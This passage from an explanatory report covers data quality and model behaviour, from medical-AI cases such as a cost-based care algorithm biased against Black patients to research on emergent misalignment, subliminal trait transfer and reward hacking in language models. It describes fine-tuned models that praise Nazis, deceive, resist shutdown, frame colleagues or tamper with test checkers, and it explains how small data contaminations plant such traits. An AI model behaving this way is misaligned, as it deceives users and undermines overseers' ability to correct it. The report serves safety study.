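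Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, ask what such variation does to comparisons between medical models. In the studies they collected, scores varied from seed to seed with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.024. They took 0.01 as typical and added it to the ordinary uncertainty in a comparison:

total variance = variance from the limited test set + δ_A² + δ_B²

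where δ_A and δ_B are the seed variations of the two models. If both are one percentage point, seeds alone contribute a standard deviation of 1.4 points to the difference, however many patients are in the test. A one-point lead would then mean very little. In their simulation, even a six-point lead in accuracy was not safe with fewer than 300 test cases.

These estimates are probably too pessimistic. The tests behind them had between 16 and 188 cases, and Jordan proved that variation in test scores overstates, on average, the variation in true accuracy. Some of the variation that Sanchez and colleagues attribute to the seed may be test-set noise that their formula already includes. They accept that the figures may be too high for larger datasets and call for large-scale experiments, but expect that differences between groups of patients could remain substantial.

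### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. Patients it scored in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme that included dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one hospital with their later costs and health.

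The program predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs over the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The developers had trained the program to predict spending, and health systems used its scores to measure need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because poverty and other barriers keep people from getting care. Even a program that predicted spending perfectly would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but that did not prevent the problem.

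This could happen without a single error in the records. They came from insurance claims, and cost is one of the better-measured quantities in medicine. Checks for accuracy, completeness and balance would have compared the spending figures with actual spending and found nothing wrong.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the quantity to predict.

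| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The models differed only modestly in how well they found expensive or ill patients, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the original program's threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows the size of the gap between the scores and patients' health, but does not predict what a retrained program would do.

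The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the label to a mixture of predicted health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### After the system goes into use

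A dataset that is suitable at launch can become unsuitable later. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 article by Finlayson and colleagues, describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the alarm was producing spurious alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues found that the same product's daily alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43% after the first Covid-19 cases, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were probably sicker.

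No inspection of the training data before 2020 could have revealed this, because the problem was a difference between those data and future patients. Hospitals can instead compare incoming records with the training data while a system is running. This would detect a sudden rise in the share of patients with fever, but it would not show how many alerts were false. The same change of camera affected some eye-disease models more than others. The size of a shift in the data is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it harms a particular model.

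### Would a better requirement have caught these failures?

Part of the explanation is that these datasets passed the wrong checks. A stricter rule could require the same proportion of ill patients from every scanner, or labels that measure need instead of spending. Zech and colleagues' balanced groups show that the first rule can remove a known shortcut. Obermeyer and colleagues say that the remedy was to change the data, specifically the labels, and that new training methods were unnecessary.

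A data rule would have helped most in the health-cost case, because anyone with the records could have compared spending and illness by race before training a model. Article 10's duty to examine what the data are assumed to measure would give a provider a reason to make that comparison. But someone would still have to suspect the assumption and have data on patients' race, which the program did not use for its predictions. The researchers actually found the problem by comparing a working system's scores with what later happened to patients.

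For shortcuts, a requirement covers only the attributes that someone has listed. Suppose the list has 20 yes/no attributes, such as whether the scan came from a portable machine and whether the patient was lying down. These can combine in

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways.

To break every link between the illness and some combination of attributes, the developer would need scans from at least one ill and one healthy patient with each combination, which is more than two million scans in total. The 1,000 scans in the earlier example could cover less than 0.1% of the combinations.

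Balancing each attribute separately is much easier but can miss a link between illness and a combination of attributes. Suppose ill patients used scanner A in the morning and scanner B in the afternoon, while healthy people did the reverse, in equal numbers. Half the patients on each scanner and half the patients in each session would be ill, but a model could identify every ill patient from scanner and session together. Such a pattern is unlikely, and a developer could look for it by checking all 190 pairs of attributes. That check would be worth doing, but it would miss patterns that involve three or more attributes or any attribute not on the list.

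Data checks can miss attributes that nobody listed. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to clean up Covid-19 X-rays. The researchers removed large age differences between the groups, avoided traces of poor image files and cropped the pictures to the lungs, but their models still picked up signs of where each image came from. They could only guess what these signs were, perhaps patients' posture or the signature of a machine reserved for the Covid-19 ward. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists some shortcuts that people can see, such as surgical ink on skin and chest drains, but also notes evidence that networks use cues people cannot see, which an inspector cannot put on a checklist.

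Repairing a dataset can introduce new faults. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that edits X-rays to add signs of a disease. Training on the edited images generally improved diagnosis and largely removed the shortcuts that the researchers had tested for. But the model still reported pneumonia too often in images with an added lung mass. It also tended to overlook a disease when another was present, because each edited image had gained only one new finding. The new dataset was better by the original requirement, and the researchers discovered this side effect from the model's predictions.

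Underspecification is the hardest case for the reply. Developers could add images from the missing type of camera, which would rule out some of the bad models. They could also leave out an input that is likely to cause errors. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney records without losing accuracy. But they expect that some aspect of any very complex model will remain underspecified. More data did not remove the problem for the larger image model in the table, which its developers had first trained on some 300 million images.

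Rules about data can therefore prevent wrong labels that someone thinks to question, shortcuts that someone has identified, and missing examples of conditions that someone expects the system to encounter. Finding an unidentified shortcut, or learning which of several models trained on the same data will work with a new camera, requires observing how the models behave. If developers must test on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data, the test can expose a model's reliance on something specific to the original hospitals, even if nobody knows what it is. Although this is a requirement on data, it applies to the test data and works by measuring the model's behaviour.

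## Why can harmless-looking data change a language model's behaviour?

The medical models failed at the tasks their developers built them for, but a language model can also go wrong on subjects unrelated to its training examples. Companies routinely fine-tune a general model on a few thousand examples of one kind of work and expect its behaviour to change only on that work. Since 2025, researchers have shown that such training can have side effects, meaning changes in behaviour outside the subject of the data. Some of the datasets that caused side effects contained nothing a reviewer would reject.

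### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for Python code, paired with answers that each contained a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and no answer warned about it. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, stated falsehoods and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment and did not find it in models they fine-tuned on secure code.

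About 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to eight test questions were misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that these rates are high partly because the original team picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6%. So the fine-tuned model usually answered normally, but sometimes gave answers far worse than anything in its training data.

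The team also tested a dataset that kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Models trained on this version behaved normally on the standard questions. This matters for data requirements because a reviewer who graded only the code would have to give both datasets the same low mark. The datasets differ in whether the assistant hides a flaw from a user who trusts it or provides the insecure code the user asked for.

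Later work has weakened the contrast. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers when the test prompt also mentioned an educational purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports rates of 2% to 5% after training on the insecure code and 6% to 8% after the teaching version, but the uncertainty is too wide to tell which is worse. A stated reason can change the effect of an example, but it is not a dependable safeguard.

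### Why a limit on bad examples may not work

A natural rule would allow only a small share of bad examples, as one might limit label errors. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether good data dilute the effect by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They asked the eight questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to write the answer inside a snippet of Python, which made the prompt look more like the training data.

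| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even a dataset that was 90% insecure code seemed safe when the model was tested with plain questions. When the questions used the Python format, cutting the share from 90% to 20% hardly reduced misalignment in GPT-4o, and some remained at 5%. On some individual questions, misaligned answers became less common as the team added more insecure code, which contradicts the assumption behind a limit on bad examples that fewer are always better.

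The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another dataset, one recipe in five was for seafood and contained something poisonous, while the rest were normal. A model trained on it gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Adding good examples afterwards did not solve the problem either. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

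Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small and artificial, and adding good data greatly reduced misbehaviour on ordinary prompts. But real training sets are also mixtures, and a few bad examples among many good ones may leave a fault that appears only in conversations that resemble the bad ones.

### Datasets with no bad items

Insecure code is at least a defect that an expert could find. The same group also fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and the model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were still the nineteenth century. They called this "weird generalization". The names were harmless and had once been correct, and a reviewer would probably have expected nothing worse than old-fashioned vocabulary.

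*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists other datasets whose individual examples are innocuous but which have caused emergent misalignment. One consists of facts that together imply a particular persona, and another of unpopular tastes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from the second, in which a user asks what music the assistant likes and it says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. This answer is not inaccurate, because there is no fact for it to get wrong, and it is hard to imagine a data-quality requirement that would exclude it.

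Training a language model on good answers can still cause misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Answer quality therefore made some difference, but choosing the best available answers did not prevent the problem.

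Not all fine-tuning is harmful. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. The chemistry result may therefore be unusual. But an assessor can infer from the controls only that good answers are generally safe, with at least one known exception.

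The side effects also differ in kind. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could show very different mixes of these behaviours. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. If the pattern holds, though, a developer who wanted to prevent deception could not rely on a dataset just because it caused little misalignment overall.

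### Numbers that pass on a preference

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it is a cheap way to copy a useful skill. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that it can also copy the teacher's traits when the outputs contain no mention of them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed the teacher model to love an animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned the student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Then they asked the student about its favourite animal. In one of their experiments, the word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of answers before training and in up to 50.4% after.

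The original explanation depends on the two models having the same starting parameters. A simplified version shows why. Suppose fine-tuning has shifted the teacher's parameters by a small amount v, while the student is still at the starting point. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jv, where J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A student that learns by reducing the squared difference takes its first step in the direction JᵀJv. The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is

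vᵀ(JᵀJv) = |Jv|²

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore never pulls the student away from the teacher's shift, and usually pulls it closer, even though that shift also produces the fondness for wolves. If the two models started from different parameters, the calculation offers no such guarantee. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with independent starting points, which suggested that a shared start was necessary.

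Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is not. They used small Pythia language models, some of which differ only in their starting parameters or in the order of their pretraining data. For each student, they trained controls on number lists from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the median rise among those students.

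| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Behaviour did transfer between models without a shared starting point, but the effect was usually tiny. Tang and colleagues also found weak transfer between models of different sizes and designs. For a data requirement, the origin of machine-written examples is therefore more informative than their content. A developer who knows that the examples came from a model closely related to the one being trained has a reason to examine the source model's behaviour.

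Findings differ on how robust the effect is. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the surrounding text, and their 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training examples. However, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer while training all the parameters of a Pythia model. The effect may therefore be common but fragile, and nobody has shown how large it is in commercial training.

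To find what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues also replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random one, keeping only how often each number occurred. These scrambled lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. At least part of the signal is therefore a pattern across the whole dataset. A filter that removes bad examples one at a time can't remove this pattern, because no single list of numbers is worse than another.

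### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Most of these experiments were designed to produce a side effect. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model in May 2026, describes one that occurred in a commercial product. The previous version, Opus 4.7, had received training in business skills and in resisting exploitation by other AI agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

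The explanation appears in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year, finding suppliers, bargaining by email and setting prices. Its score is its final bank balance. Anthropic ran both versions at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Final balance at "max" effort | Final balance at "high" effort |
|---|---|---|
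| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Andon Labs reviewed the newer model and found no clear instances of the worrying behaviour seen in other recent models. Opus 4.8 also fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business ability while keeping the model's conduct ethical.

Anthropic is well placed to know what changed, and has little reason to invent a fault in its own training. But the system card does not compare two models that differ only in the business training, or estimate how much dishonesty that training caused. The phrase "contributed to" also allows for other causes. Opus 4.8 differs from its predecessor in many ways, so the difference in their balances does not measure the effect of removing the training. The card also does not describe the training tasks or examples. They may have been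 as harmless as their purpose, or they may have rewarded bluffing, which would make the side effect less surprising.

The business training would have looked like a strength if judged by relevance and completeness. A company that sells a model for commercial work could reasonably require training in negotiation and spotting fraud, and the newer model's losses suggest that a model performs worse without it. An assessor who applied that requirement to both training sets might well have preferred the one used for the model with the dishonesty problem.

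### The same data with a different training recipe

The outcome also depends on how developers use the data. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models, with two random seeds for each open model. They compared every model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning itself. They asked the models to finish neutral sentences. A model trained on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", while its counterpart trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

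GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the twelve open models showed it with both seeds. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, became significantly misaligned with only one seed. This is underspecification of the kind that D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers.

The length of training mattered too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its 40 training steps and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than its secure counterpart. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. OpenAI does not give outsiders intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced that model's learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, to 3% of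 its previous value. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

Other researchers are less sure that developers can avoid the side effect so cheaply. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly rose as the error on the training data fell. They tried several schedules for changing the learning rate during training, but none gave clearly better conduct at the same training error. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship across models from different families. Let p be how often a model shows the trained behaviour on the subject of its training data, and q how often it shows it on other subjects. Then approximately

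Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and a and b are constants. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along this line. In other words, it reduced the side effect by weakening the intended learning.

These findings may be compatible. With invented values of a = −2.5 and b = 1, a model that shows the behaviour 95% of the time on the training subject shows it about 20% of the time elsewhere. If the developers stop training when the rate on the training subject is 80%, the rate elsewhere is only about 5%. Giving up a modest amount of intended learning can therefore greatly reduce the side effect. On this account, stopping early is still useful, but it does not separate the two kinds of learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the later layers of a model partly separated them, because the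 model learned the unsafe behaviour well on the training subject but spread it less to other subjects.

These experiments hold the dataset D in M(D, c) fixed and change the behaviour by varying the other training choices, c. An assessor who approved the insecure-code dataset because it had not harmed one model's behaviour would have little evidence about a larger model, or even about the same model after another twenty steps. Evidence about a fine-tuning dataset has to include at least a record of the model, the learning rate, the number of steps and the layers trained.

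### When the data are tasks and scores

In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks and an automatic way to score its attempts, rather than answers to imitate. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually depends on whether the program passes a set of tests. Models sometimes learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might make the program stop before the tests can run.

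MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied the side effects of reward hacking in coding tasks that the company used to train its products. They first gave a model information about possible hacks, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents added to its training. After the model learned to hack during reinforcement learning, it also became misaligned in tests unrelated to the coding tasks.

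Outsiders could not check this directly, because Anthropic's models and tasks are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and public programming problems. When the instructions described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to use them under most training settings.

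Broad misalignment was much less consistent. In the version with synthetic documents, only the two Olmo models learned to hack, and their average misalignment across the tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of this misalignment came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model that differed only in their random seed scored 65% and 39% on that test. On the open-ended questions from the insecure-code study, no Olmo run in this version exceeded 4%. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model.

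A training setting unrelated to the data also changed the result. During reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with this penalty still hacked, but more often wrote out reasoning as if they were solving the problem honestly. They also saw less broad misalignment in these runs. They do not know why, but suggest that the models may have memorised the hack without reasoning about it.

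Data rules are poorly suited to this kind of training. A reviewer could find every programming problem clear, correct and relevant, because the fault is in the scoring and has an effect only when the model finds it. The model learns from its own attempts, which do not exist until training is under way. Limiting the share of faulty tasks does not help much either, since a model can reuse a hack that works once wherever the same weakness occurs.

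Article 10's duty to examine what data are assumed to measure comes closest to addressing this problem. Passing the tests is a proxy for solving the task, much as spending was a proxy for medical need in the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. But reinforcement learning searches for ways to pass the tests without solving the task. A useful requirement might have developers try to cheat their own scoring system before training, then read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts during training, which is already a test of the model's behaviour.

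Ordinary fine-tuning data can also make later hacking more likely. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built number puzzles in which a model could either find the answer or tamper with the program that checks it, so that they could count both kinds of success. Models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed it. Reinforcement learning then made tampering more common and spread it beyond the original puzzles. A dataset with 99% good examples would pass many quality checks, and the other 1% might have done little harm if the developers had stopped after fine-tuning.

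### Competing explanations

The most popular explanation is that fine-tuning selects a persona. During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text in the voices of many characters, including honest experts, swindlers and fictional villains. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. On this view, fine-tuning on new examples shifts the model towards the character most likely to have written them, and the model adopts that character's other habits as well.

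The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the helpful assistant over a malicious one, and that the malicious one is twice as likely to write each piece of unexplained insecure code. Ten such examples multiply the malicious assistant's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. If the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, both assistants would write it, so the odds would hardly change. The same reasoning applies to the outdated bird names, which a nineteenth-century author is far more likely to use than a modern one. Training does not literally perform this calculation, but the analogy explains how many slightly unusual examples could add up to a large change.

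A team at OpenAI found some support for the persona explanation inside the models. It identified patterns of internal activity associated with misaligned personas and showed that changing them changes the behaviour. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, training would use such patterns because adopting the persona is a shortcut that quickly reduces the error on the examples. To explain why some effects spread and others do not, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas tied to particular instructions. The effects of training spread widely if it alters the default persona, but tend to stay in one context if it alters a local one. This might account for models that misbehave only when Python formatting or fishing trips are involved.

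Li and colleagues reject the persona account. They argue that fine-tuning changes a model's answers to a prompt in proportion to how closely the prompt resembles the training data in the original model's representations. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. When they told a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference. They also rewrote datasets in another format while keeping the content, turning medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, which is hard to explain if only the author's character matters.

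The correlation probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. Resemblance also does more to explain where the misbehaviour appears than what form it takes. It does not explain why insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis in particular. Both accounts may be partly right, with the content of the examples determining how the behaviour changes and resemblance determining how widely the change spreads.

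Forgetting may also play a part. Fine-tuning can overwrite a model's earlier safety training and let older behaviour from pretraining return. This would help to explain why popular chemistry answers did harm. It also fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more, although they caution that those models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.3, between fine-tuned models' scores on individual questions and the scores of the same models before any safety training. Different datasets also lead to different behaviour, whereas forgetting alone would bring back much the same behaviour each time.

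Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, because supporters of each account have tested it on different models, datasets and training settings. A sensible data requirement depends on which account is right. If personas explain the effect, reviewers should read a dataset as a whole and ask what sort of author would have produced it. If resemblance explains it, they should pay most attention to uses that look like the training examples, in format as well as subject. If forgetting explains it, safety tests should be repeated after fine-tuning, even when the data are excellent. Asking about the author might have led a reviewer to reject the insecure code, and perhaps the bird names, but it could not have revealed a preference for wolves passed on through lists of three-digit numbers.

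## Can anyone predict behaviour by reading the training data?

If data are a good proxy for behaviour, someone who reads a dataset should be able to predict what a model will do after training on it. Two groups tested this in 2026 by showing people fine-tuning data for language models without the results, then comparing their predictions with how the trained models behaved. One group asked readers which side effect a dataset would cause, and the other asked forecasters whether a dataset would cause a particular failure.

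### Choosing among eight side effects

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Each has about 150 questions and answers. The collection covers eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, treating drunk driving as safe, and answering as if it were the nineteenth century.

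One dataset consists of friendly answers to everyday questions, such as what to cook with a rotisserie chicken or how to explain carrying the one in addition. A model fine-tuned on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home". The model sometimes gave such answers before fine-tuning too, but its score for this behaviour rose from 0.10 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

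Twenty-five machine-learning researchers each reviewed nine datasets. For each one, they saw ten examples, could open the rest, and then chose one of the eight behaviours. One dataset was an attention check with an obvious problem, and Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who failed it. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

After the study, the team found that each of the 64 datasets caused at least one behaviour besides the intended one. The team therefore counted an answer as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset caused, which raised the score for random guessing to about 50%. The table gives the results under both scoring methods.

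| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |
| Random guessing | about 50% | 12.5% |

The researchers' advantage over guessing is small but probably real, since the 95% interval around it is about 14 points wide. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and they were right more often when they felt more confident. A professional reviewer with a whole day for each dataset might do better.

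The 86% overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol can predict behaviour from training data. About two-thirds of the 64 datasets made the fine-tuned model resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers, without reading anything. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour in 82 trials. It answered "resisting shutdown" in 64 of these, and 44 of those answers counted as correct. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to discuss its shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer. If so, this side effect has little to do with what the examples contain. The 57% is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol learned something from reading the data, because it is more than four times the score for guessing.

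### What a test on hard cases can show

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that cause a side effect, and much of the search favoured those that other models rated as natural and hard to predict. One search method alone involved fine-tuning a model on about 190,000 datasets. The size of the collection therefore does not show how common such datasets are in companies' training data, and the 63% does not estimate how well people would do on typical data.

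The human study used equal numbers of datasets whose intended behaviour had been identified by none, one, two or all three of the model reviewers. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on datasets where all three models had identified the behaviour, but only 5 points above chance where all three had missed it. They also did worse when the data looked more natural.

Every dataset in the test had a side effect, and readers could not choose "none of these". The study therefore cannot measure how often they would raise a false alarm about harmless data, which matters because an assessor usually has to decide whether there is a problem at all.

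The selection does show that many datasets can look ordinary to informed readers and still change a model's behaviour. This is a particular concern if approval depends on such readers. A developer who keeps revising a rejected dataset until a reviewer accepts it is carrying out a crude version of the same search, perhaps unintentionally. The accepted version may still have the original problem but no longer show signs of it.

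Some of the unpredictability comes from training itself. When the team fine-tuned new copies of the model on 540 datasets from a follow-up collection, only 66% of the datasets clearly reproduced the intended behaviour. The effects were often small, and the model had only 1.7 billion parameters. However, 72% of the original datasets produced their side effect in all five of the other models tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters. The figure was 53% among the datasets that all three model reviewers had missed. Much of the effect therefore comes from the data, at least when developers keep the training settings fixed.

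### Will this dataset cause this failure?

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark closer to the question an assessor faces. It has more than 5,000 cases, each combining one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 types of failure, such as deception, flattery or deliberately poor work. For each case, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure more common.

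Ten of the datasets show a single kind of bad behaviour, subtly enough that a monitoring model did not flag the examples as unsafe. Six contain harmless factual questions and answers. The other sixteen come from real collections of post-training conversations, and ten of these have bad examples mixed in.

Chen and colleagues tested each model before and after fine-tuning with 200 multiple-choice questions per type of failure, asking each question 20 times. They counted a case as a failure only if bad answers became significantly more common, by more than that model's usual drift after training on harmless facts. In about 15% of failures, the increase was less than one percentage point. The final test used the five most capable models and nine datasets held back from the forecasters' training, and 95 of its 426 cases (about 22%) were failures.

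The main score was AUROC, which Zech and colleagues called AUC in their pneumonia study. Here it is the chance that a forecaster ranks a case that went wrong above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Seventeen leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly to predict behaviour. The models due for fine-tuning scored 0.448 when forecasting their own behaviour, slightly worse than guessing. In a smaller comparison, showing forecasters more than 100 training examples did not help. Telling them how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data raised three forecasters' scores from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76.

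GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well in Ye and colleagues' test, was no better than chance at the yes-or-no version of this task. The two studies used different datasets and fine-tuned different models, so the comparison is loose. But it may be easier to recognise what kind of harm a dataset could cause than to judge whether the effect will be strong enough to appear.

### Combining a reading of the data with base rates

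Chen and colleagues did better when they split the judgement into parts. One model searches all 1,000 examples in a dataset, reads between 100 and 200 of them and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second model uses the report and some raw examples to score how coherently the data push towards each type of failure. The forecast then uses four inputs:

- α, how often this type of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs with other models and datasets
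- γ, the dataset's score for this type of failure
- B, the dataset's highest score for any type of failure
- b, how often the model gives the bad answer before fine-tuning.

Each input is rescaled so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then learns a weight for each from past cases:

log-odds of failure = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

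The forecast is 12% when all four inputs are average and 48% when γ and B are both one standard deviation higher. γ and B are almost perfectly correlated, and leaving out γ does not make the forecasts worse, so the negative weight on γ does not mean that data which teach deception make deception less likely. The large weight on B means that the worst tendency in a dataset helps predict other failures too, as one would expect from emergent misalignment.

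This method scored 0.801. A version that used only α and b, without reading the data, scored 0.736. Much of the performance therefore comes from knowing which failures are common. Reading the data helps more when comparing datasets for the risk of one particular failure, where it raised the score from 0.70 to about 0.80.

Reading the training data did not improve the forecasts within a single dataset. The only term that differs between models, b, has little influence. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. The weak correction is a serious gap, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that the same insecure code badly affected some models and hardly affected others.

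The 0.801 score is also based on only nine test datasets, six of them from the same collection of conversations. Across 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the score ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### What these scores would mean for an approval

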